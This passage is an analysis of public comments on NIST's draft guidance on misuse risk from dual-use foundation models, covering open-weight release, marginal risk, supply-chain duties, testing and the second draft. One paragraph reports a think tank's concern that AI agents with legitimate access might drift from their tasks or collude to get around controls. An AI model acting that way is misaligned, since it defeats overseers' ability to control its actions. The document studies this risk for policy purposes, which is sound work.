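
Schuett and colleagues also advised developers not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. This rule, too, compares a model with a baseline, but the baseline is an odd one. The rule would have blocked few releases of general-purpose models, because open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and it permits the release of a dangerous open model as soon as a slightly better closed model exists. It would have more effect in biology, where the best specialized tools are often open from the start.

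Neither side addressed the other's strongest point. The groups that favored assessing marginal risk did not explain how to account for many small increases in risk, although the Princeton researchers wanted developers to keep updating the baseline as more models came out. MIRI did not explain what the public would gain if a developer withheld a model no more dangerous than those already available.

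### Who answers for what people do with the weights

The AI Alliance objected to NIST's focus on the companies that train models, because many other organizations decide how people use those models. It listed seven steps in building a business application, from defining the use to deploying and monitoring the product, and noted that different organizations carry them out. The risk of an ability also depends on the product, since summarizing a restaurant's lunch options is less sensitive than summarizing threats from a terrorist organization.

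The AI Alliance said NIST should either advise everyone in the supply chain or limit its advice to risks that the original developer is uniquely placed to reduce. It warned that developers would otherwise have to "micromanage" other people's businesses. SIIA (2024), the software trade association, wanted guidance for the whole supply chain, and Stanford HAI (2024) wanted similar documents for other companies in it.

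Mozilla described how one group can release an open model, another can modify it, and a third can combine it with components from elsewhere. It asked whether four models with 4 billion parameters each, running together, would count as one dual-use foundation model. Together they would have 16 billion parameters, but perhaps no single developer planned the combination or knows about it.

ICLE invoked the legal principle that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider," the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot is often better placed than the model's developer to stop it from revealing account details. But NIST's draft concerned deliberate misuse, where the party deploying the model may be a criminal gang. The gang could prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking anyone, but policymakers can't rely on it to do so. The cheapest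 realistic precaution may then be the developer's choice of training data, a host's decision to remove a modified model, or a repair to the software under attack. Under ICLE's principle, responsibility therefore falls on different parties for different threats, and sometimes on the developer.

The Princeton researchers wanted much of the defense to happen at the "attack surface," the place where an attack has its effect. For propaganda, this is usually a social media platform. A developer could give platforms a tool for recognizing its model's output, even if it did not offer the tool to the public. The researchers admitted that skilled propagandists could use an open-weight model instead, but thought the tool would still catch less skilled propagandists.

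Schuett and colleagues agreed that other companies mattered, but wanted to add duties for them without reducing the original developer's. They suggested that downstream companies follow the guidance where appropriate and exchange warnings with the developer. They also thought developers should favor cloud providers that check who their customers are before large training runs. Finally, they suggested considering limits on how other companies may adjust a model. Attackers could ignore such limits once the weights are published.

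CDT and Data & Society made a more practical proposal. They wanted developers to warn other companies that adapting a model might accidentally weaken its safeguards. Developers could also supply tests and filters, as Meta had done for Llama and Google for Gemma. The AI Alliance asked for much the same thing. It agreed that open developers should identify the most significant risks, attack their own models before release and provide safety tools, but it did not accept that they could control what happened afterward.

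Mozilla's own solution, to define misuse as a violation of the model's license or terms of service, was less convincing. Mozilla also asked NIST to adopt a clear definition of "open source," such as the Open Source Initiative's. Open-source licenses allow any use, so under Mozilla's definition of misuse, attacking a hospital with an open-source model might not count.

### Advice that assumes monitoring and recall

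In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024), then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, judged nine of the 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix fully incompatible with open release. He read another, which suggests considering when to make weights widely available, as advice not to publish them. The remaining four apply during training, so any developer can use them.

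His count shows how little NIST offered open developers in place of the measures they could not use. Ball asked for advice on emerging methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, which the draft mentioned only briefly. The count doesn't prove that NIST was biased, because suspending accounts and withdrawing access are real advantages of closed models, and a list without them would be less useful to closed developers.

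Ball also argued that powerful open models had been available throughout AISI's existence without causing a major security incident that would not have happened otherwise. This was reasonable evidence about the models of 2024, but not about more capable ones. He added that NIST released a testing tool on the same day as the draft, and that the tool worked only on open-source models. He took this as a sign of their value to safety researchers.

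Jung called the draft "inherently hostile to open sourcing AI models." He cited its suggestions to limit access to a model's capabilities and to return to an earlier version after misuse, which developers can't do once people have the weights. He wanted NIST to publish separate guidance for open and closed models, or at least to mark which practices applied to each.

Mozilla called three of the seven objectives "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI: preventing theft, managing risk before deployment, and responding to misuse afterward. In some projects, contributors share code and weights throughout development, so there may be nothing secret to steal and no single moment of release. This fairly describes a community project, but not a company that trains a model privately and can still decide not to publish it.

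Mozilla and Stanford HAI both supported open release but disagreed about how much developers should monitor the use of their models. Mozilla argued that collecting data from people who run a model on their own computers would probably violate their privacy, even if a developer could do it. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) objected to NIST's suggestion that a safeguard might still be worthwhile if it reduced users' privacy. Stanford HAI, by contrast, wanted developers to learn more about how people use their models and publish the totals, as social media companies do in their transparency reports.

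MIRI acknowledged that its advice would discourage companies from publishing the weights of the most powerful models, and argued that this was desirable. Because tests can miss dangerous abilities, it recommended that companies release powerful models through an API and prepare a procedure for withdrawing them quickly. It did not discuss what researchers or small companies would lose without the weights.

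Jung wanted different advice for developers of open models so that they would not have to meet conditions designed for closed models. Schuett and colleagues also wrote that NIST should treat these developers "differently," but they wanted them to consider alternatives to publication and assess highly capable models more extensively before release. They cited both the benefits of open models and the difficulty of correcting a mistake. Omaar's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a summary of the Center for Data Innovation's filing, also called for guidance tailored to both open and closed models.

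CDT and Data & Society took a position between these. They feared that companies would read the draft as forbidding any release until the developer had addressed every risk through safeguards in the model itself. For some risks, no adequate safeguard of that kind exists yet. They wanted NIST to state that a developer could still release a model if its benefits clearly outweighed the remaining risks, and thought this especially important for open weights.

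This is the most workable answer for ordinary models, and it would also have addressed much of Jung's complaint. It helps less with a model that might enable a pandemic, because being unable to monitor or recall such a model is a serious reason not to publish it. NIST would have misled developers if it had left that reason out.

### Whether testing was ready

Almost everyone agreed that the science of testing was immature. NIST acknowledged this near the start of the draft, where it listed the main difficulties. CDT and Data & Society complained that NIST then presented its seven objectives as though these difficulties did not exist or were easy to resolve. They also thought the list omitted a basic difficulty, which was that developers often lacked good ways to build safeguards as well as to evaluate them.

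SIIA wanted NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where none existed. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to recommend research into methods that did not exist yet, instead of advising companies to use them. In an article on the draft, Abbate and Lekas, who work for SIIA, urged NIST to have its consortium of outside organizations improve the document before NIST finalized it, because "quality is more important than speed."

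MIRI made nearly the same criticism. It found the draft's language too optimistic and wanted NIST to distinguish what developers could already do from what they hoped to do. But it reached the opposite conclusion about releases, writing that "uncertainty often calls for greater caution." A model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may succeed with another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation, so a company that tests only for the first kind could gain a false sense of security.

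A hypothetical calculation shows how the groups could agree about tests but disagree about releases. Suppose that 10 percent of new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test clears every safe model but also half of the dangerous ones. Of 100 models, it would clear 90 safe ones and 5 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A trade association could reasonably say that such a weak test should not decide whether a company may sell its product, while MIRI could reasonably say that 5 percent is far too high for a release nobody can undo. A better test would help both, but until there is one, the result depends on what a developer should do by default.

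SIIA's label would make the guidance less misleading but would not settle that question. MIRI's approach would settle it for powerful models, but would also block some that would have turned out to be safe. Neither group tried to estimate how often its preferred default would be wrong.

Other commenters focused on improving the tests. Stanford HAI noted that only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. NIST had asked for a description of each test detailed enough to repeat it, but Stanford HAI thought companies would interpret this differently. It wanted NIST to list what companies should report, such as the prompts, the settings and how they prepared the data. It also wanted companies to release the test's code and data where possible, and to disclose any overlap between the test questions and the model's training data, which can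 inflate scores.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Stanford HAI cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Stanford HAI therefore advised developers to treat test scores as a lower limit on a model's abilities and to repeat their risk assessments after release, as users discover better techniques. This advice is in tension with its request that the guidance not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk." If tests tend to underestimate models, a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, particularly when the developer cannot reverse the release.

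Schuett and colleagues described two ways a test could mislead. A model might do well on questions about weapons of mass destruction because it had memorized the test, or it might have real knowledge that users cannot draw out or apply. They suggested checking results against studies of how much the model helps people. They considered capability thresholds more reliable than estimates of harm, but the difficulties they described also affect measurements of capability.

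CDT and Data & Society wanted red teams to include both technical experts and people who understand how crimes happen. A team of specialists in complex hacking might overlook simple phishing, and a team of virologists might overlook disinformation about an outbreak. The groups also wanted developers to tell testers about known jailbreaks, since many are easy for ordinary users to find. They recommended consulting outside experts when results are ambiguous, because a company's own staff have an incentive to choose the reassuring interpretation.

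### How voluntary advice could become a legal duty

SIIA warned that NIST's advice might not stay voluntary because legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law, and it cited Colorado's new AI act as an example. That act deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it doesn't show that states would also adopt this document. SIIA wanted NIST to consider, before finishing each practice, what would happen if a regulator required it.

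Courts could also give the guidance legal weight without any new law. In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a court may consider published guidance as evidence of what is reasonable. If criminals used an open-weight model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the company had published a model it could not monitor when NIST had advised developers to watch for misuse. The company would have a better defense if NIST had labeled the relevant practice aspirational.

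ICLE went further, saying the draft appeared to recommend "a broad liability framework" for developers, though NIST had not assigned legal liability to anyone. ICLE wanted courts to work out developers' duties case by case, considering how much control each company had. That approach could have made the guidance more influential, because judges will look for evidence of good practice and a NIST document would be an obvious source.

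Several commenters described the voluntary practices as if they were compulsory. The AI Alliance wrote that one practice "mandates" safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of its filing, called the guidelines "rules" and praised their "whistleblowing requirements." Because specialists on both sides wrote this way, SIIA had some reason to worry that legislators and judges might also treat the practices as compulsory.

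EPIC had the opposite worry, that companies would ignore the advice. It wanted "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" to get developers to adopt it, but did not specify them. MIRI wanted companies to commit firmly to stopping development or limiting deployment if a model crossed certain limits, which qualified outsiders would set or approve. Schuett and colleagues recommended that companies report some information directly to the government, including estimates of misuse risk before a release.

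The safety groups did not answer SIIA's legal argument, and their requests would have made the problem it raised harder to avoid. A court or regulator can enforce a numerical limit or an outside review more easily than a vague practice, because it can easily check whether a company complied. Precise guidance can also protect companies, because those that follow it can prove they were careful. Open developers would get less of that protection unless NIST gave them alternatives to monitoring and recall.

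SIIA also feared that publishing details of misuse risks would expose companies to lawsuits and give attackers "a roadmap for malicious behavior." MIRI wanted documents to be public by default, but developers would first check whether the information was dangerous and, if so, share it only with suitable people, such as regulators and auditors. This addresses the danger to the public but not the risk of lawsuits.

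### Requests from both sides

Mozilla and GovAI's researchers both wanted lighter expectations for some developers. Mozilla proposed levels based on a project's size or impact, since a volunteer group cannot do everything a large company can. GovAI's Schuett and colleagues would have reserved the most demanding practices, including safety cases, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta's largest open model at the time, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb, well below that threshold. The researchers' separate advice to assess highly capable open models more carefully could still have applied to it.

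They also wanted NIST to clarify which models the guidance covered. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the order's conditions on size and training method, or about 120 without narrow ones such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks. They suggested covering biological design tools, even those outside the order's definition, but excluding models that produce only images. That exclusion would have fit poorly with the guidance, which listed sexual images of real people among the harms.

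Better incident reporting also had wide support. The Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to track misuse after deployment, and Mozilla wanted public datasets of significant cases. Stanford HAI recommended a system that would help regulators spot new risks, while Schuett and colleagues wanted reports to include near misses. The AI Alliance warned that developers of open models might have to search news stories and social media to learn about incidents. A shared system could help them, because victims and security companies could report cases the developer would never see.

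Commenters also often raised protections for outside researchers. The Center for AI Policy praised NIST for recommending legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Stanford HAI wanted more detail, including a way for researchers to appeal when a company accuses them of breaking its terms of service. These protections matter most for closed models, whose developers can cut off a critic's access.

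Several groups wanted NIST to broaden its guidance. The Center for AI Policy joined MIRI in asking NIST to cover models with the wrong goals as well as misuse. EPIC, CDT and Data & Society wanted NIST to include bias, which they considered part of misuse. CDT and Data & Society noted that automated data filters often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ people. If tools for detecting fake intimate images also worked poorly for LGBTQ people, they would fail a group that such abuse disproportionately targets.

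### Groups that had also written to NTIA

The groups that wrote to both NTIA and NIST took much the same positions each time. But NIST was advising developers, so opponents of government restrictions now had to say what a responsible open developer should do.

In March, Mozilla and CDT organized a letter that urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models, according to Mozilla's announcement, *Mozilla, Center for Democracy and Technology call for openness and transparency in AI*. Both still defended openness in September. Mozilla also asked for advice on how communities of developers could agree on acceptable risks and build safeguards together. CDT, which had given NTIA a long constitutional argument against restrictions, gave NIST detailed suggestions for testing and documentation.

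SIIA quoted its earlier comment to show that it had always opposed a single approach to open models. In the same passage, it had told NTIA that developers could reduce risks through staged release, less than fully open access and limits on who receives the weights. These measures resemble the suggestions in NIST's appendix that Jung considered hostile to openness. In September, SIIA therefore objected less to such measures than to advice that did not distinguish between models.

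Stanford HAI continued to rely on marginal risk and could now cite NTIA's report in support. The Center for Data Innovation had opposed restrictions in March and praised AISI's "proactive best practices" in September. These positions are consistent because the practices left release decisions to developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) also commented in both consultations. The Center for AI Policy had told NTIA to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming public. In its September summary, it did not mention weights but praised NIST's use of risk thresholds, which could lead a company to keep weights private without a government ban.

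## NIST's second draft and the comments on it

AISI released its second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order that had called for it. The new draft is almost 60 pages long, excluding endnotes, about three times the length of the July 2024 draft. It keeps the seven objectives and is still voluntary.

In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, AISI said it had drawn on comments from more than 70 experts. It listed five main changes: more emphasis on marginal risk, better advice for open models, advice for other companies in the supply chain, an appendix on evaluations, and appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. AISI did not say who had asked for each change, but the September 2024 filings show where many of them came from.

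### Marginal risk becomes the scope

In its July 2024 draft, NIST asked developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other tools, but did not base the whole document on that comparison. In the second draft, in January 2025, NIST wrote that the guidance "applies to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces." It called this marginal risk and cited NTIA's report and Kapoor and colleagues' paper. The AI Alliance, Mozilla and Stanford HAI had all wanted NIST to rely on the concept.

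NIST again applied the comparison to both open and closed models. A developer could therefore conclude that the guidance does not cover a closed model that is no more helpful to scammers than its rivals.

Mozilla had wanted the glossary to define "misuse risk" itself as marginal risk. NIST instead kept the general definition, the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and added that risk combines the probability of a harm with its size.

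The revision did less for commenters who wanted NIST to consider benefits. Jung of TechFreedom had complained that NIST left benefits out of its comparison with existing models. In the July draft, NIST had told developers to weigh a model's potential benefits when setting risk limits, but it dropped that line from the second draft. It now mentions an increase in expected benefits only as a possible reason to revise planned safeguards, and asks developers to consider the costs and benefits of the safeguards themselves. A table in the chemical and biological appendix lists benefits beside risks for seven kinds of capability, but NIST gives no method for weighing them against each other.

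### What changed for open models

Most of the changes for open models are small alterations to existing passages:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | "Manage the risks of model theft" | Protect the model from unauthorized access "(if necessary)" |
| Choosing a release | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
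| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| If no safeguard is sufficient | Change the development plan, or do not develop the model | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |
| Publishing weights | Consider when public download is appropriate | Consider offering an API first, to learn about the model's effects |
| Monitoring published weights | Consider other ways to detect misuse (none named) | Keep a channel for reports of misuse, and work with hosting sites against versions made for misuse |

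The words "if necessary" address Mozilla's criticism that the objective on theft was misaligned with open-source AI. Mozilla had also asked for lighter expectations for small projects, and NIST now says that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. NIST did not set out separate levels of expectations, so a volunteer group still has to decide which practices to skip.

The revised wording makes publication easier to justify. Under the July draft, a release had to meet a condition, whereas under the January draft, the developer chooses a strategy based on its assessment. But NIST kept its warning that developers have very few ways to stop people from sharing and modifying weights after publication.

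The advice on monitoring is an improvement because developers of open-weight models can follow it. If someone uploads a version fine-tuned to write malware, the developer can report it to the host, but monitoring will not reveal what people do with private copies. Starting with an API is practical for a company but does not suit a project whose contributors share weights throughout development.

The new appendices are less useful to open developers than the main text. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests tiers of access. Users might have to prove their identity to get help planning experiments, and their institutional affiliation as well to get help with laboratory work. NIST would put the tightest restrictions on capabilities such as spreading a dangerous agent. These tiers depend on checking each user, which nobody can do once the weights have been downloaded. In the same appendix,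 NIST warns that a thief with the weights could train a model on biological data its developer had left out. NIST does not add that anyone could do this with published weights, a point the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had made to NTIA about Evo.

### Advice for the rest of the supply chain

The July draft had named other companies and agencies in a short passage and said they were not its focus. NIST replaced that passage with a section on eight groups, from cloud companies to the public. Cloud companies can protect weights in their data centers. Hosting sites can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and they can watch for and report evidence of it. Businesses that adapt a model can start from the developer's information and then manage the risks of their own product. Government agencies can study sensitive threats in classified settings and help society withstand misuse.

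SIIA, the AI Alliance, Stanford HAI, GovAI's researchers and the joint filing from CDT and Data & Society had all asked for something like this. But Stanford HAI had wanted similar documents for other companies, and the draft gives each kind of company only a paragraph that mostly refers back to practices written for developers. The paragraph for hosting sites does not explain how to recognize a dangerous model.

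NIST also added a category of protections outside the model, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing weaknesses in infrastructure. Like the Princeton researchers, NIST suggests giving software companies early access to models that are good at finding flaws. It cautions that many organizations install fixes slowly and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

### How to measure misuse

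The appendix on evaluations sorts tests by their setting, how evaluators grade them, how much the model does by itself, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. The tests range in cost from multiple-choice questions to trials in which a novice follows the model's advice in a real laboratory, working with a harmless organism with properties similar to a dangerous one's. NIST also separates tests that indicate how dangerous a model is from tests that can only rank it against other models or people.

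Stanford HAI had wanted NIST to list what companies should report about a test. The new draft gives examples, including the prompts, the settings and how the evaluators collected and prepared the data. CDT and Data & Society had objected that NIST's list of difficulties left out the poor quality of safeguards, and NIST now describes them as "often underdeveloped and brittle."

SIIA had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for them. NIST did not label individual practices, but it added a footnote conceding that some objectives may be hard to achieve in full given the current state of the science. It also removed the word "aspirational" from its definition of an objective, which makes the objectives sound firmer.

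NIST weakened some of its guidance on outside scrutiny in the second draft. In July, it told developers to rely on external red teams that were "meaningfully independent," but the January draft lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. NIST also dropped its advice that developers share their risk practices with independent people who are free to publicize failures.

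### The chemical, biological and cyber appendices

The two appendices on particular kinds of misuse take up nearly half of the document. Of the requests in the main September filings, SIIA's request for technical guidance on every practice comes closest to what the appendices provide.

NIST divides the obstacles to a chemical or biological attack into technical, operational and motivational ones. A model may explain a laboratory procedure but cannot supply the equipment. It could also make an attack look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up. NIST wants studies of human helpers and chatbots to include enough people to rule out a worrying effect. It also wants them to look closely at the best performers, because a few highly successful people may be dangerous even if the average barely changes. Both points apply to RAND's small study of biological attack planning.

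When tests conflict, NIST advises developers to be cautious and avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is the closest the draft comes to MIRI's position that uncertainty calls for greater caution.

NIST describes three ways a model could add to the harm from cyberattacks. Existing attackers could attempt more attacks (automation), more of their attempts could succeed (attainment), and more people could become able to attack (accessibility). The appendix then bases a calculation on these three effects.

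### A release decision worked through

NIST gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20 percent of a criminal group's time. An attack that used to take ten days now takes eight, so the group can carry out five attacks in 40 days instead of four. The marginal risk is therefore 0.25 times the baseline. NIST warns that the true effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

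The other figures here are invented. If attacks of this kind cost their victims $4 billion a year, the model would add $1 billion. Its developer has decided to tolerate no more than $600 million. It adds safeguards and estimates what risk remains under each kind of release:

- **Closed release:** Monitoring stops half of the additional attacks, which leaves $500 million. This is within the limit, but NIST recommends a margin of safety, and $100 million may be too little when the estimates are so rough.
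- **Open release:** Criminals can run the model without monitoring, so nearly the full $1 billion remains. The developer should modify or delay the release.

The developer could offer an API first and give software companies time to fix flaws with the model's help. If their repairs cut the expected increase in attacks from 25 percent to 10 percent, publishing the weights would add $400 million, and the developer could go ahead.

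This procedure still has the problem of a rising baseline. NIST counts "existing models" among the tools attackers already have and tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change. After the release, the baseline is $4.4 billion. Another model that adds 10 percent would cost victims $440 million more, which is also acceptable. Five such releases in a row would each add less than $600 million, but together they would raise annual damage from $4 billion to about $6.4 billion. The sixth would exceed the limit, but only because this developer set its limit in dollars. A limit of 15 percent per release would allow 10 percent increases indefinitely.

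NIST doesn't suggest a cap on total damage or a fixed date for the baseline, although it says an assessment can consider the baseline risk as well as the added risk. In July it had recommended a risk threshold for every threat profile, which could naturally have included a cap. The January draft refers only to an organization's general "risk tolerances."

Comparing models directly can also mislead. In another of NIST's examples, laboratory studies have found that model A gives substantial help with making viruses. The developer of model B finds that its model does much worse on questions about laboratory work, and might conclude that the risk is manageable. But B could be much weaker than A and still be dangerous. Relying on the comparison is especially risky if A is a closed model with working safeguards and B's developer plans to publish the weights.

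### Whose requests NIST adopted

The AI Alliance later stated, fairly, that "NIST adopted many of our recommendations." NIST embraced marginal risk and wrote advice for the whole supply chain, two of the Alliance's main requests. The Alliance had also warned that open developers might have to learn about misuse from news stories. NIST now recommends a channel for reports and, for cyber misuse, watching forums, news and security advisories. But several other groups had made the same main requests, so it is unclear how much influence the Alliance had by itself.

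The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) claims more modestly that several changes were "aligned with" its earlier feedback, such as greater detail on timelines across an AI model's life. NIST did add a diagram that matches the objectives to stages of development, and it tells developers to test a model during training, after training and again once it is part of a product. But the July draft had already described risk management as iterative. The *Response to the RFC* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had recommended a larger change, reorganizing all seven objectives to follow a model from assessment before training to analysis after an incident, but NIST kept its original structure.

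In September the Center for AI Policy praised NIST's use of risk thresholds, but NIST then removed the advice to set a threshold for each threat.

NIST left several other requests unmet:

| Request | Who made it | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on accidents or models with the wrong goals | MIRI, Center for AI Policy | Still outside the scope |
| Include bias | EPIC, CDT and Data & Society | Still outside the scope |
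| Separate advice for open models, or labels on each practice | TechFreedom | One set of practices, without labels |
| Absolute limits for the most severe risks | MIRI | None |
| Cover biological design tools | GovAI's researchers | Left out, with a note that they need further consideration |
| Reserve the most demanding practices for the largest models | GovAI's researchers | No computing threshold |
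| Say that a developer may release a model whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks | CDT and Data & Society | No such statement |

The last omission matters most for open weights. Without that statement, a developer that cannot reduce a risk through safeguards has little guidance on whether large benefits would justify publishing the weights anyway.

### The comments of March 2025

AISI kept the comment period open after Trump revoked the order. In its *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), NIST had set a deadline of March 15 and promised to post all relevant comments in docket NIST-2025-0001. It had cited its own governing statute as well as the order, so it could continue without a presidential instruction.

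The Center for Democracy & Technology called the draft "a marked improvement." It welcomed the advice for other companies and accepted that one document could not cover bias and accidents as well as misuse. It also praised "more robust guidance" on weighing benefits against risks, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's removal of its most direct advice on the subject.

The center mainly asked for independent experts. Companies may need their own staff for work that involves secrets, but employees have a strong interest in the result. The center wanted outsiders to help write threat profiles, design tests and join red teams, and to have access to models before release. It wanted these outsiders to include social scientists, because a virologist or programmer may know little about how criminals behave or how abusive images spread. In effect, the center was asking NIST to restore and extend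 the independence that NIST had weakened in January.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted NIST to explain the purpose of each document it asked developers to produce, because internal records need a different form from public ones. The Center suggested that hosting sites such as Hugging Face set norms for documenting misuse risks, much as they had for describing models. This would suit open-weight models, since the host is often the one place where every user sees the same information.

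It warned that monitoring should not give developers indiscriminate access to users' conversations. It pointed to Clio, an Anthropic system that gives the company anonymous, aggregated information about how people use its models. A developer can use such a system to monitor its own service while protecting users' privacy, but the system cannot collect anything from a model running on someone else's computer.

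The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked for changes based on the think tank's own research. It recommended seven distinct stages of development instead of NIST's overlapping ones, so that each safeguard would have a clear place. It also proposed a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed and why particular safeguards failed. NIST already recommended checking detection systems periodically. The proposal would have extended these checks to a company's whole response and encouraged the company to share what it learned.

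The Institute for Security and Technology also worried that when several AI agents act on one another's decisions, it becomes hard to trace a result back to what any person intended, and so to say who is liable. It asked NIST to treat a model as a possible insider threat, because an agent with legitimate access might drift from its task or collude with other agents to get around controls. That threat goes beyond the draft's scope because it can arise without anyone deliberately misusing the model.

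The institute encouraged companies to follow its voluntary advice by arguing that good practice is profitable. It cited a report by the consulting firm Bain in which organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from AI of those without one. Well-managed companies may be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI, so the report is weak evidence that following NIST's guidance would raise profits.

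The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it, promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith, and report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. It asked NIST to clarify which documents companies should share beyond their public reports, and to add an appendix with examples of releases at different levels of openness. It also repeated its request for separate guidance on technical dangers such as loss of control.

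The request about the order of decisions is sound, because a company that first learns its model adds 18 percent to a risk can easily persuade itself that 20 percent is acceptable. The appendix on openness would have given open developers what they still lacked most, a worked example of a decision to publish weights.

None of these three groups made marginal risk a main complaint. They still disputed who should check a developer's judgment, whether developers should have to set their limits in advance, how far developers may monitor their users, and whether guidance on misuse was enough.

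### A draft with no final version

As of December 2026, NIST has not issued a final version of the guidance or announced its withdrawal. NIST's announcement still lists the draft as available for comment through March 15, 2025, and its list of the center's news includes later publications but no final version of the guidance.

The project appears to be dormant. In a March 27 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the center's guidelines as AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, and said guidance on securing AI agents and preventing distillation would follow. It did not mention AI 800-1, the misuse guidance. The center's stated priorities at the time were to speed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, track competition with China, and protect American AI from adversaries.

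Several later documents take up parts of the subject:

| Document | Subject | Related part of the misuse draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Measuring capabilities |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for analyzing test results | Interpreting tests |
| AI 800-4 | Practices and challenges in monitoring AI after deployment | Watching for misuse |
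| SP 2400-801, draft open for comment until February 22, 2027 | Measuring how much AI improves what people can do | Studies of people working with a model |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2 as guidance for the technical staff who test AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and acknowledges that evaluators cannot answer every question with such tests. AI 800-3, which NIST announced in its *New Report*, deals with analyzing test results. NIST says evaluators reach more valid conclusions when they state which statistical model they are using. SP 2400-801 is the closest successor to the chemical and biological appendix, where NIST had called studies of people generally more reliable than expert opinion about a model's answers.

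These documents continue the draft's work on measurement and monitoring. None of them is about how much risk a developer should accept or when it should publish weights, so NIST's only detailed advice on those decisions is in the unfinished draft.

The center has also changed how it handles comments. For AI 800-2, NIST invited comments by email and said it did not plan to publish them, though the emails could still be subject to public disclosure. Without published comments, outsiders will find it harder to trace who asked for a change and whether NIST made it.
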